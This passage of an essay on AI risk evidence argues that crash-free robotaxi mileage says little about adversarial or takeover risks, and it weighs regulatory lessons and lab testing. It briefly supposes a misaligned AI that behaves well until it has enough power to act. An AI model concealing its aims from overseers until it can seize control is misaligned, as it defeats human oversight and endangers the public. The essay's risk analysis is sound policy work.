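Even excellent evidence about car crashes may reveal little about the most serious AI risks. The mileage calculation assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of failure, whether or not anyone is watching. This is a reasonable approximation for errors such as misreading a traffic cone, but an attacker chooses when and where to cause a failure. So 275 million miles without a failure are almost no evidence that the fleet is safe from a takeover tomorrow.

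A misaligned system that behaves well until it has enough power to act breaks the assumption in a similar way. It also makes the updating formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's model misleading, because the formula lowers the estimated risk after every year without a disaster. Society would grow more confident in the system and adopt it more widely while it was still dangerous.

Supporters of the warning argument can reply that what institutions learn from self-driving cars also applies to other AI risks. The Cruise case gives regulators good reason to demand complete footage immediately instead of relying on a company's description. Waymo's second construction zone incident is a reason to test a fix independently before lifting a restriction. Rules for reporting incidents, protection for staff who disclose them and the power to suspend a service would also be useful for dealing with a misaligned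 model.

This reply is right about institutions but does not supply the missing evidence. A transport regulator that has become good at investigating crashes still can't tell whether a language model would help someone attack a power grid. That evidence has to come mainly from tests, such as attempts to make a model break into a simulated network, and from monitoring how people use the model.

Gans calls such tests lab learning. They don't require wide adoption, so a developer could hold back a dangerous model without losing much of the evidence. That makes the case for waiting stronger for these risks than for robotaxis. But the need to replace old equipment won't delay the model's release, so a developer or a government has to choose to delay it.
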